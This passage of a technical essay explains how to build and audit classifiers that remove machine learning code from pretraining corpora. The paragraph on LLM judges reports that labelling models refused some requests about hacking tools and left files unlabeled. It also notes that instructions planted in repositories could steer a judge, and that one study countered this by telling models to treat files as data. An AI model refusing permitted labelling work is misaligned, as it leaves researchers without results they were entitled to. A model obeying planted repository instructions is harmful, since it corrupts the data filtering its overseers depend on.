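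*Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Novel Programming Language Topic Classification Workflow* (Zhang, Tian and Guizani, 2025) describes a classifier of this kind that recognises C++ features from strings of one to five characters. Its average F1 score was 0.90, but its precision on "inline" functions was only 73%. When it had to locate these functions within a file, precision fell to 25%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it reacted to words like "define", which contains "ine". A classifier for machine learning code could similarly misclassify a game whose code uses the word "torch" for an object the player carries, because "torch" is also the name of a machine learning library.

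Zhang and colleagues also took their labels from hand-written rules, so the 0.90 mostly measures how well the classifier copied those rules. A developer who used the import check to label training files would have the same problem. One remedy is to delete the import lines from those files before training, so that the classifier has to learn other signs.

Other classifiers use text about a project, such as its README and description. They convert this text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a small model learns to predict labels from those numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "Trains a neural network to name plants" and "deep learning for botany" should be close even though they share no words. This method has little text to use when a repository is undocumented.

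A code encoder is a small language model, pretrained on code, that a developer trains further to label files by their contents. It can learn patterns that span several lines, but many encoders accept only a short passage. To detect AI-written code, Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used an encoder that takes 512 tokens, so they gave it the first 256 and the last 256 of each file. A filter that did this would miss a training loop in the middle of a long script.

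An LLM judge needs no training. The developer puts a definition of machine learning code in the prompt, adds a file or a project description, and asks for a label and a reason. Judges are the most flexible of these classifiers and the most expensive. Repositories now often contain instructions addressed to AI models, and a judge might follow them. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) dealt with this by telling the models to treat every file as data. The models also refused some requests about hacking tools, which left the files in those requests unlabeled.

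### From a codebook to a cut-off

Most projects that train a classifier begin with a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions. In *GitHub Template Repositories*, Da Silva, Abbassi and colleagues (2026) set out to sort starter projects that programmers copy. One researcher went through 100 Python templates by hand, found that eight categories from earlier studies covered most of them, and added six more categories. A filter for machine learning code could use the graded list as a first codebook, with rulings on awkward cases such as PyMC and the program that aims a ball.

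The next step is to have a strong model label a sample and compare its answers with people's. On the 100 Python templates, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the researcher 91 times and GPT-4o-mini 74 times, so Da Silva and colleagues chose DeepSeek. Two researchers then labelled 192 templates from a fresh sample and settled their differences without looking at the model's answers. DeepSeek matched their agreed labels on 164 templates, or 85%. Some decline was likely because the team had picked the model that did best on the first 100 templates, which were all in Python, so 85% is the better estimate of its accuracy.

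Running a strong model on a whole corpus often takes too much compute, so developers train a small one to imitate it. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) did this in *SmolLM2* to build Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code. They had Llama 3 70B rate files from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and trained a separate encoder for each of 15 programming languages on 500,000 examples. Keeping only files that scored at least 3 reduced about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion. At that cut-off, the encoders had F1 scores above 0.7 for most languages.

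These scores measure agreement with Llama, not with people. If Llama regularly overrates tutorials, the encoders will learn to do the same, and their F1 scores won't reflect the error. Educational quality is vague, though, and a classifier for a more definite topic might do better.

The last step is to set the cut-off. Ben Allal and colleagues tried different values by training a model on the filtered code and testing its programming ability. They settled on 3 for most languages and 2 for Java. Gomez, Lovell and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe for Discovery*, used a cheaper method in a study that asked which GitHub repositories belong to the University of California. They chose the cut-off with the highest value of Youden's J:

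J = recall − false alarm rate

This works reasonably well when both classes are common, but it would be a bad choice for a filter. Suppose that a developer is choosing between two cut-offs for a corpus in which 0.7% of repositories are machine learning projects:

| Cut-off | Recall | False alarm rate | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 12% |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 53% |

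Youden's J is higher at the low cut-off, but 88% of the repositories deleted at that cut-off would not be machine learning code. Instead of choosing the cut-off by Youden's J, a developer should calculate precision at the corpus's real base rate and decide how much recall to give up for higher precision.

### Running cheap checks first

A cascade saves money by running the cheapest check on everything and passing only what it flags to more expensive checks. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used a word list first and then a learned classifier.

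How much compute a cascade could save depends on how much an LLM judge uses. *CodeGraph* (Pennino, Gurioli et al., 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model to label the subject, algorithms, programming style and design patterns of about 145 million Stack-Edu files. This took about 400,000 GPU-hours, or ten GPU-seconds per file. Each of the four kinds of label had its own prompt, so one prompt takes perhaps 2.5 GPU-seconds per file.

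Now imagine a corpus of a billion files, of which 10 million are machine learning code. Suppose every stage catches 95% of the machine learning files that reach it, and a small encoder takes a hundredth of a second per file. The numbers of files that pass each stage are also invented:

| Stage | Files examined | Machine learning files among them | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import and keyword rules | 1,000 million | 10 million | Almost none |
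| Small encoder | 50 million | 9.5 million | 140 |
| LLM judge | 15 million | 9.0 million | 10,400 |

The judge flags 8.6 million of the 9.0 million machine learning files. If it also flags 5% of the 6 million files without machine learning code that reach it, the cascade deletes 300,000 files by mistake and has a precision of about 97%. The cascade takes about 10,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 694,000 for running the judge on every file.

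The cascade also makes far fewer mistakes than the judge would alone. If the judge ran on the whole corpus with the same 5% false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 50 million files, and its precision would be only 16%. This comparison slightly favors the cascade, because the files without machine learning code that reach its last stage are the ones that look most like machine learning. If the judge wrongly flagged 20% of those, the cascade's precision would still be about 88%.

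Filtering in stages lowers recall because later stages can't recover machine learning code that an earlier one misses. Three stages that each catch 95% of the machine learning code reaching them together catch only 86% of it. The first rules should therefore be very broad, even if they pass a lot of physics and statistics code to the encoder.

### How well do classifiers sort whole repositories?

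*Automatically Categorising GitHub Repositories by Application Domain* (Zanartu, Treude and colleagues, 2022) is a useful starting point from before LLM judges became common. It used about 5,000 popular repositories that other researchers had sorted by hand into six categories. A classifier built with LightGBM, a decision-tree library, learned to predict each repository's category from embeddings of text such as its README and description, along with its topic tags, licence, programming languages, top contributors, names of top-level files and folders, and counts of stars, forks and releases.

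The classifier was right 72% of the time. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 31% of the time. After the team merged application software with system software, accuracy rose to 75%:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Application and system software | 73% | 59% |
| Documentation | 84% | 74% |
| Libraries and frameworks for the web | 74% | 86% |
| Other libraries and frameworks | 76% | 77% |
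| Software tools | 72% | 66% |

The team then tried 50 less popular repositories, and accuracy fell to 58%. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%, but even 71% would be a decline. Zanartu and colleagues suspect poor documentation was the cause. By their measure, text accounted for 94.9% of the classifier's predictions. This is probably an overestimate, because the measure counts how often the model uses each input and most of the inputs were text embeddings. Adding the non-text information raised accuracy from 67% to 72%. The "less popular" repositories had a median of about 170 stars, far more than most projects get, so a classifier that depends on READMEs may do even worse on a real corpus.

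LLM judges do better on average. Gomez and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort university repositories into six types, and it matched their labels for 90% to 92% of 300 repositories. More than half of the 300 were course materials, and it labelled about 98% of those correctly. But it correctly labelled only seven of the 12 dataset repositories and one of the four documentation repositories. Machine learning code would be a rare class in any ordinary corpus, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a judge would detect it reliably.

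The study's codebook would also leave many machine learning projects unidentified. Any software written for a course counts as "education", so a student's neural network would get the same label as an essay-marking script. A filter should classify a project's subject separately from its type.

Zarzycki did ask the two questions separately. This census, from October 2026, covered 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and recorded which had instruction files for AI coding agents. To compare projects with and without these files, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled nearly 12,000 repositories by type and by whether they focused on AI. It used only the name, description, topic tags, main language and home page. Zarzycki then labelled 29 repositories without seeing Haiku's answers, with the README and latest release available:

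| Question | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI focus | 27 of 29 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| Project type | 16 of 29 | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.63 |

(Kappa is agreement corrected for chance.)

This small check gives some evidence that a short description of a popular project usually shows whether the project is about AI, and less often shows what type of software it is. The check is too small to show that Haiku would make a good filter. If AI focus is treated as a yes-or-no question, the agreement and kappa imply that only six or seven of the 29 projects were about AI, so missing one would lower recall by about 15 percentage points.

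The check is even weaker evidence about precision. As a rule of thumb, when a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* negative items, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is about 14% for the 22 negative repositories here. At that rate and a base rate of 0.7%, even a filter with perfect recall would have a precision of only about 5%. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a reviewer would need to test about 3,000 negative repositories and find no false alarms.

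AI focus is also broader than what a filter should remove, because it covers agents and other applications of language models, which are near the bottom of the graded list.

### Files and fragments of code

*CodeGraph* gives each file a subject, which could help a developer find machine learning files. But Pennino and colleagues let the labelling model create its own subjects, which left about 37,000 after merging. The developer would have to decide which of these count as machine learning, and some machine learning files would probably have other subjects. In the team's example, a program that finds the shortest paths between regions of the brain comes under "neuroscience", and a program that trains a neural network on brain scans might too.

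Unreliable labels for individual files can still produce an accurate label for a repository. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes a classifier for files that configure AI coding tools, which matched human labels on 81.7% of files, about as well as Claude Haiku. The classifier's agreement rose to 93.6% on files where most of the human labellers agreed. Repository maturity levels based on the classifier's file labels matched those based on human labels for 34 of 35 repositories. File-level errors could likewise matter less when a filter decides whether a whole project involves machine learning, but not when it chooses individual files to delete.

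The hardest of these tasks is also the closest to recognising machine learning techniques in code. In *A Methodology for Investigating AI Patterns Prevalence in Software Repositories*, Perera, Piyumal and colleagues (2026) searched 100 Python AI projects for techniques such as forecasting with classical models or giving a language model access to tools. Embedding whole files worked poorly. Results improved a lot when they grouped functions that call one another, even across files, and embedded each group.

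No labelled dataset existed, so the team used active learning. They trained a model on a few examples, labelled the cases where its two highest-scoring classes had the closest scores, retrained it, and repeated. After four rounds, the model was 56% accurate over eight classes, including "None". Always predicting "None" would have been about 24% accurate.

| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
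| Forecasting with classical models | 69% | 79% |
| Looking up documents for a language model | 67% | 64% |
| None | 56% | 54% |
| Giving a language model tools | 42% | 35% |

This result probably understates how well the method would do on typical code, since the team deliberately labelled confusing examples. Distinguishing AI techniques from one another is also harder than distinguishing AI from web design. But the study lacks the evidence a filter needs about fine-tuning, training and alignment of language models. The team found only four examples of these, too few for a separate class, so they put them in "None".

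### Can people trust an LLM judge's labels?

A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still make different mistakes from theirs. *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026) used a language model to decide whether repositories followed a particular style of software design. Two researchers checked 50 repositories and agreed on 45. The model also agreed with the first researcher on 45, but its five disagreements were all on repositories where the researchers agreed with each other. Reviewing only the repositories the researchers disagreed on would therefore have missed all five of the model's errors.

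Using several judges doesn't fully solve this. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used three language models to label the purpose of code changes. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.84, but with 618 human labels at only 0.69 to 0.71. Combining the models raised agreement with the human labels to at most 0.72. In Zarzycki's census, too, Haiku agreed much better with a larger Claude model about project types (0.82) than with the human reviewer (0.43). Models that learned from similar text may share misunderstandings, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

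Disagreement between models is more informative. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the models disagreed about roughly one change in six, and the majority vote was right on only about half of those. A developer with limited time could check such cases first, then a random sample of the unanimous ones to catch mistakes the models share.

Some classification errors wouldn't matter to a filter. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted changes to language model projects into 15 categories, with 82.6% accuracy on GitHub and 78.8% on Hugging Face. Most errors were between overlapping categories, including training infrastructure. Confusing two categories does no harm if the filter would delete both, but it matters if one is training and the other is inference, and the developer wants to keep some inference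 code.

### Unfamiliar languages and rare classes

A classifier can score very well on code that resembles its training data and much worse on other code. Chauhan and Nur's entry in the SemEval-2026 competition is an example, although its task was to tell AI-written code from human-written code. The training data was 91% Python, with a little C++ and Java, and consisted entirely of solutions to algorithm problems. The test data added languages such as JavaScript, PHP and Go, research and production code, and passages that mixed code with text.

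The encoder's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes) was 0.993 on held-out examples from the familiar data but 0.845 on the test, even though Chauhan and Nur had designed the training to cope with new languages. The encoder wrongly flagged 24% of the human-written code in the test. A filter for machine learning code might do better or worse, but a similar rise in false alarms would make its precision very low.

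A filter trained on well-documented Python projects may misclassify C++ inference engines, Julia programs and projects with Chinese READMEs, because they differ from its training data. Da Silva and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing templates whose READMEs were not in English, which excluded 22% of their Python templates. A training-data filter can't leave that much of a corpus unclassified. Its developer should label test examples in every major programming language and several human languages, and report the results for each language separately.

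Chauhan and Nur's second experiment shows how accuracy can mislead when one class is very common. The encoder classified each piece of code as written by a person or by one of ten families of language models, and 88.4% of the examples were by people. It learned to label almost everything "human", which gave it an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of only 0.086. Giving the rare classes more weight in training raised macro F1 to 0.345 and lowered accuracy to 78.7%. Similarly, a filter that flags nothing is 99.3% accurate on a corpus where 0.7% of repositories are machine learning projects.

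### Learned classifiers or import rules?

Gomez and colleagues give the most direct comparison of costs, because they tried several methods on one task. These are their estimates for 236,000 repositories:

| Method | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword scores | Free | 18 minutes |
| Embeddings and a small classifier | $3.42 | 17 hours |
| GPT-5 mini | $113 | 21 days, with one request at a time |

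The keyword scores produced many false alarms, the small classifier did better, and GPT-5 mini did best. At the same price per repository, GPT-5 mini could label all 395 million public repositories on GitHub for about $190,000, if many requests ran in parallel. A company training a frontier model could afford that. However, this price is for labeling repositories from their descriptions and similar information, and having the model read every file would cost far more.

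Learned classifiers are clearly better than rules at judging purpose. In labeling the purpose of code changes, keyword rules agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.38, compared with about 0.70 for the language models. Import rules are better at identifying which libraries a program loads, since a proper parser makes almost no mistakes there, and they don't depend on a project having a README.

Rules are much easier to audit than encoders or LLM judges. If an import rule wrongly deletes a file, the developer can find the line responsible, correct it and predict which other files the correction will affect. A word-frequency model is nearly as easy to inspect. Developers can't trace an encoder's mistakes in this way, and retraining it to correct one mistake may alter its decisions elsewhere. An LLM judge can write a plausible reason for each label, but that reason may not be what produced the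 label. Its answers can also vary from one run to the next. Pennino and colleagues chose a model with public parameters so that others could repeat their work, but because they ran it with some randomness, a second run could label some files differently.

A developer who uses a judge should save its label and reason for every file, the exact prompt, and the model version. Files that the judge and the import rules label differently are worth checking by hand. If the judge flags a file that loads no known framework, the file may use a framework that is missing from the list. If it clears a file that calls PyTorch, the file may be a physics simulation, or the judge may have missed the training loop.

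## Which machine learning code escapes detection?

Comparing the import rules with an LLM judge reveals only the files on which they disagree, so machine learning code that both miss goes undetected.

### Code without the usual signals

A programmer would recognise much of this code at once. Andrej Karpathy's *llm.c*, for example, trains GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without a machine learning framework. The table gives public examples of code that a filter could easily miss:

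| Kind of code | Public example | Signal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models written from scratch | *llm.c* (C and CUDA), numpy-ml (NumPy) | Framework imports |
| Other languages | Flux (Julia), torch for R, llama.cpp (C++), Candle (Rust) | Anything that expects Python |
| Wrappers and in-house frameworks | Hugging Face's Transformers, Huawei's MindSpore | A short list of framework names |
| Copied library source | The copy of llama.cpp inside the app Ollama | Dependency files |
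| New frameworks | NVIDIA's cuTile | Lists and training examples that predate them |
| Files that need context | The data scripts in *llm.c* | Most clues inside the file |

The simplest version of *llm.c* is about 1,000 lines of C in one file. An import check finds nothing in it, although it is pretraining code, which belongs near the top of the graded list. The repository also has a PyTorch program that trains the same model, for checking the C code's output. A filter applied to whole repositories would probably catch the project, but one applied file by file would delete the PyTorch program and keep the C one. Versions in other languages are harder to catch because Karpathy asks people to put them in separate repositories, and the ones in Java, Swift and Zig may contain no PyTorch.

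Python programmers can also do without a framework. These three lines of NumPy make a guess, compute the gradient and update the parameters:

```
error = pictures @ weights - answers
slope = pictures.T @ error / len(pictures)
weights = weights - 0.001 * slope
```

Some machine learning code doesn't contain "backward" or "step", so a filter can't find it by searching for those words. The same code could also be used to predict house prices from floor area, which is ordinary statistics, so the filter needs more evidence, such as several layers or the word "attention".

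Many published searches, including the one by Morovati and colleagues, cover only Python. The full training set in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* has 56 million Python files and about 68 million in C, C++, R, Rust and Julia combined. If one in a thousand of those 68 million is machine learning code, a Python-only filter misses about 68,000 files. An import list for each language, with entries such as "using Flux" for Julia and "library(torch)" for R, would catch some of these files. Import lists won't catch llama.cpp, which runs language models in C++ and has its own code for the arithmetic. To catch it, the filter would have to recognise operations like attention.

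Code that uses a framework through a wrapper library may never name the framework. For example, a script can fine-tune a model with Transformers without mentioning PyTorch. Gao, He and colleagues (2023) used a method that would help to find such libraries in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*. They searched the Python Package Index for every package that requires PyTorch, then for every package that requires one of those, and repeated this until they found no new packages. In data from November 2021, this gave 3,278 packages for PyTorch and 2,567 for TensorFlow. Their counts imply that about 500 of the PyTorch packages require it only through another package.

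A developer could repeat this search every few months and add the results to the import list, after grading them because about 9% of the popular packages in the PyTorch group were for sciences such as biology and physics. The search can't find a framework that a company built independently, such as Huawei's MindSpore, or a private wrapper that nobody uploaded to the index. Import names can also be ambiguous, because two packages can share one.

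Checking dependency files can miss a library whose source code has been copied into a project, since the project has no reason to list a library it already contains. Ollama, an app for running language models on a personal computer, has kept a copy of llama.cpp in its repository. Copying can also make the import check fail, as it does on PyTorch's own repository. If someone copies the Transformers folder into a project, the detector treats "import transformers" as a local import and skips it.

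New frameworks keep appearing. Yu and colleagues date cuTile, a language for GPU kernels, to December 2025, and Tile Kernels, a library written in another new language, TileLang, to April 2026. A list of frameworks from mid-2025 would include neither. A learned classifier may also miss them, because its accuracy often falls on unfamiliar code.

Finally, some files can be recognised as machine learning code only by reading the files around them. One script in *llm.c* downloads a small collection of Shakespeare, converts it to tokens and saves them as 16-bit numbers. Its use of GPT-2's tokeniser is a clue to its purpose, but a script that only downloaded and saved the text would contain no such clue.

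### Code outside source files

The training set in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* has about 81 million Markdown files, more than it has in Python. Most READMEs are written in Markdown. The set also includes nearly 3 million files in TeX, which many researchers use to write papers, along with GitHub issues, pull requests and documentation.

A filter that deleted only source files would leave much machine learning material in the documentation. The README of *llm.c* contains the commands for a training run, a log of the falling losses and a script that tries four learning rates. The repository also has a tutorial that explains step by step how to write layer normalisation.

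Issues are bug reports and discussions, and people often paste in a short program that reproduces the bug. Pull requests are harder for a filter to classify, because a patch shows the changed lines and often omits the imports at the top of the file. The Stack v2 team started with about 300 million pull requests and kept about 3.3 million. A developer can easily remove those from a flagged repository. But the team kept only 100 from any repository with more than 1,000, so PyTorch's own pull requests would be a tiny part of the total. Most of the others come from projects that the filter may never have flagged.

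Question-and-answer sites have the same problem. On Stack Overflow, people answer the question "Why do we need to call zero_grad() in PyTorch?" with short training loops, and many answers on the site leave out the imports. Markdown and web pages usually mark where code begins and ends, so a filter can extract these passages and check them separately. The filter needs a parser that can handle incomplete programs, and it shouldn't require an import.

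Machine learning code in papers and textbooks is the hardest to detect. Papers often give an algorithm in pseudocode, which no parser accepts, and a textbook may spread one program over a chapter. Gao and colleagues found three popular packages that accompany books or courses, including nlpia, which contains the examples from *Natural Language Processing in Action*. A filter could find the package from its imports but miss the same code in the book. Yu and colleagues list a dozen guides, courses and exercise collections about GPU programming, and note that developers can add such material to pretraining data.

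Detecting explanations written in prose requires a text classifier or a word list. A broad word list like the one Tice and colleagues used would also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

### Forks and copies

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, which people usually make to change it. If a developer removes Karpathy's *llm.c* repository by name, a fork that still has an old README stays in the corpus. This fork would stay on GitHub even if Karpathy deleted the original. *What happens to the forks when deleting the original repository?* (ChuckLu, 2021) quotes GitHub's rule that when an owner deletes a public repository, its forks remain and one of them becomes the new parent.

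People also copy single files and functions. Källén and colleagues cite a GitHub study in which 71% of Python files were exact copies of the other 29%, even with forks excluded. They cite another study in which 86% of Python functions were copies of the remaining 14%.

This makes it risky to remove a library by deleting its repository. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked up 583 million files from The Stack v2 in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public code and its history. About 15% of the files had appeared in more than one project. For two thirds of those, or 61 million files, The Stack v2 credited a different project from the one where the file first appeared. If a PyTorch file were credited to another project, deleting the PyTorch repository from the dataset would not remove that file.

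Deduplication removes many of these copies. Exact deduplication computes a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents and keeps one file per hash. The Stack v2 also did this for whole repositories, which removes unmodified forks. But changing a single character changes the hash, so a fork with an older README counts as a new repository.

Near-deduplication finds files that are almost the same. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how the first version of The Stack used a method called MinHash for this. It treats each file as a set of short, overlapping runs of words, and estimates how much two sets overlap:

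similarity = runs in both files / runs in either file

If two files share 180 runs and each has 20 of its own, their similarity is 180/220, or 82%. Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so MinHash reduces each file to a small set of hashes and compares only the files whose hashes partly match. With a cut-off of 70%, the pipeline would treat the two files above as duplicates. It would miss a training function of 50 runs pasted into a file of 1,000, because the similarity is at most 5%.

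Machine learning code can also escape detection if deduplication comes before filtering, because the only surviving copy of a data loader may be in a repository with no training script to identify it as machine learning code. A safer method is to label every copy, give them all the label that most strongly indicates machine learning, and then remove duplicates.

The developer should spread labels this way only when each label describes a single file. A filter that flagged a whole repository and then deleted every matching file elsewhere would remove licences, empty files and date converters from thousands of unrelated projects. In the study that found 71% of Python files to be copies, the most copied file was empty.

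### Auditing the unflagged files

To measure how much got through, a developer can have people label a random sample of the files that the filter kept. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 files out of a million, and 8,000 of them really are machine learning code. People then label 2,000 of the other 990,000 files and find four that the filter should have caught:

missed files = 990,000 × 4 / 2,000 = 1,980

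recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,980) = 80%

Another sample of the same size could easily have contained two or seven missed files instead of four. The exact 95% interval runs from about 540 to 5,060 missed files in total, so recall could be anywhere from 61% to 94%. If people labelled 20,000 files and found 40 missed ones, the range for recall would narrow to about 75% to 85%.

Lawyers use this audit, called an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a court case. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, reviewers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383, which implies that the software missed between 400 and 3,000 out of 100,000.

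Small samples can also make a filter look better than it is. In an example from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Reviewers check 100 of the 2,000 documents that the search returned and 100 of the 100,000 that it didn't. Their estimates of recall average 31%. About one time in 20, they find no missed documents and estimate recall at 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own software therefore have an incentive to choose a small sample.

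The developer also needs to check the flagged files. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unflagged documents can overestimate recall. In the example above, if only 6,000 of the flagged files were machine learning code, recall would be 75%.

Labelling mistakes matter more than usual here because real hits are rare. If people wrongly label one ordinary file in a thousand as machine learning code, they add about two false hits to the four real ones, so a second person should check every hit.

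It helps to sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among C++ files or the unflagged files in flagged repositories. The developer then estimates the number of missed files in each group and adds the estimates. But the rest of the corpus still needs a large sample. If people label 1,000 files from a group of 940,000 and find no machine learning code, that group could still contain about 2,800 missed files.

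### Comparing two detectors

Another method compares two detectors and doesn't require labelling any unflagged files. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) apply it to searches for research papers and trace it to C. G. J. Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose detector A correctly finds 8,000 machine learning files, detector B correctly finds 6,000, and 4,800 are in both sets. A found 80% of B's files. If the detectors work independently, A probably found about 80% of all the machine learning files too, so there are about 10,000:

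total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 8,000 × 6,000 / 4,800 = 10,000

Together the detectors found 9,200 different files, so both missed about 800. By Webster and Kemp's formula for the standard deviation, chance would usually move that figure by no more than about 80 in either direction. People have to remove false alarms from both sets before making this estimate, because 1,000 false alarms from A alone would raise the estimated total from 10,000 to 11,250.

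The small margin of error is misleading, though, because the method assumes that every file is equally easy to find. If the corpus also contained 2,000 machine learning files in plain C, which neither detector can recognise, the three counts and the estimate of 10,000 would stay the same. But the true total would be 12,000, the number of files missed by both detectors would be 2,800, and A's recall would be 67% instead of 80%.

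The estimate is also too low if both detectors merely find the same files difficult. In this example, A and B are independent within each group:

| Group | Real total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python with a known framework | 8,000 | 7,200 | 5,600 | 5,040 | 8,000 |
| Everything else | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Both groups combined | 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 5,120 | 9,375 |

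Both detectors mostly find the easy Python files, so their results overlap more than they would by chance. The combined estimate is that they missed about 500 files, but they actually missed 3,120. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the right answer, but only if the developer knows which groups to separate and both detectors find some files in each.

Choosing detectors that rely on different evidence also helps. An import check and a classifier trained without import lines would be a reasonable pair, but two LLM judges would probably share many mistakes. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups of reviewers with different levels of skill. Its method counts how many documents exactly one reviewer found, how many exactly two found, and so on. If many were found only once, the reviewers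 probably missed many more. This method still can't count files that no detector is able to find. Webster and Kemp acknowledge this weakness in their method, but argue that a minimum estimate of what a search missed is better than none.

### Hiding a framework from the detector

Neither method shows how the filter will handle a framework that doesn't exist yet. A developer can simulate this by removing an existing framework, such as JAX, from the import list, the keyword rules, the training examples and the judge's prompt. The developer also has to remove libraries built on JAX, such as Flax and Optax, because their names would help the filter recognise JAX projects. The developer then measures the finished filter's recall on hand-labelled JAX projects.

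The test should use the whole cascade. If the first stage looks only for listed frameworks and JAX isn't on the list, a file that uses only JAX will never reach the judge.

Suppose the filter catches 90% of the code that uses known frameworks but only 50% of the hidden JAX code. If a tenth of the machine learning code in next year's corpus uses frameworks that the filter doesn't know, and JAX is typical of them, overall recall would be about 86%.

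JAX may not be typical. Much of its code looks like NumPy, which is in the training data of any classifier trained on Python. A pretrained encoder or an LLM judge was probably also trained on a lot of JAX, and editing the prompt can't remove that knowledge. A better test for those detectors is a framework that appeared after their training data ends, such as cuTile for a judge whose data stops before December 2025.

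A test with one framework is small, so the developer should repeat it with several frameworks and with a whole language such as Julia. The developer should restore all the removed items to the list before running the filter on the real corpus.

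## What would the filter's errors do to the trained model?

An audit shows how many mistakes the filter makes, but not how much they affect a model trained on the remaining files. The best available guide to that effect is a set of experiments in which researchers trained models without data on viruses, medicine, weapons or hacking.

### Counting the errors

In a corpus of a million code files, of which 50,000 (5%) are machine learning code, a filter with 95% recall and a 3% false alarm rate would remove 47,500 of the machine learning files and miss 2,500. It would also wrongly remove 28,500 of the other 950,000 files, so its precision would be 62.5%. If only 1% of the files were machine learning code, the same filter would remove 9,500 files correctly and 29,700 wrongly, and its precision would be 24%.

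A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cut-off. With invented figures for a lower and a higher cut-off, the trade looks like this:

| Machine learning share | Cut-off | Recall | False alarm rate | Correctly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low | 99% | 10% | 49,500 | 95,000 | 500 | 34% |
| 5% | Middle | 95% | 3% | 47,500 | 28,500 | 2,500 | 62.5% |
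| 5% | High | 80% | 0.5% | 40,000 | 4,750 | 10,000 | 89% |
| 1% | Low | 99% | 10% | 9,900 | 99,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | Middle | 95% | 3% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 500 | 24% |
| 1% | High | 80% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 2,000 | 62% |

The filter's precision is much lower in the second corpus, but a model trained on that corpus would be no worse at ordinary programming than one trained on the first, because the middle cut-off removes 3% of the ordinary code from each. The false alarm rate is a better measure of the harm to the model than precision, which describes the deleted files rather than the ones the model learns from.

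The filter's errors aren't random, so they could do more harm than losing a random 3% of ordinary code, which would probably make no measurable difference. If 15,000 of the 28,500 wrongly removed files come from a group of 20,000 physics simulations, the training data loses three quarters of those simulations but only about 1.5% of the other ordinary code.

The missed files aren't a random sample either. They make up 0.3% of what remains after filtering in the first corpus, but they may include programs like *llm.c*. A model would learn far more about training language models from such a program than from the average fine-tuning script.

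### Two filters for dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. It used a language model to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon, then flagged any training document with at least two of those terms. This flagged about 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. One model was trained without any of the flagged documents. For another, a learned classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens and cleared nearly half of them.

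Both filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, as did an unfiltered model for comparison. The team tested them on questions about biology related to biological weapons. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their other abilities, such as everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, were intact.

If the classifier was roughly right, nearly half of the documents that the word list removed in the final phase were harmless. Removing them did not visibly damage the model's other abilities, though the team warns that standard tests could miss some damage. The result still suggests that a developer can accept fairly low precision when the wrongly removed material is a small part of the corpus.

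Anthropic's own experiment had a weaker effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a cut-off. They then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

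(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, code or general knowledge. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is loose because the models and questions were different, but the two experiments show that filtering can do anything from removing nearly all of a model's knowledge of a subject to making the model modestly worse at it.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. They tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content, had the highest F1 score at 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so in one version of the filter the small model ran first and Sonnet helped make the final decision. The model trained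 on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small model alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test.

In a cascade that ends in an LLM judge, the judge may score very well on a few hundred clear-cut examples and still miss the machine learning files that matter most to exclude. A developer can detect this only by training models on the filtered data, though small models may be enough.

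### Machine learning code that the filter misses

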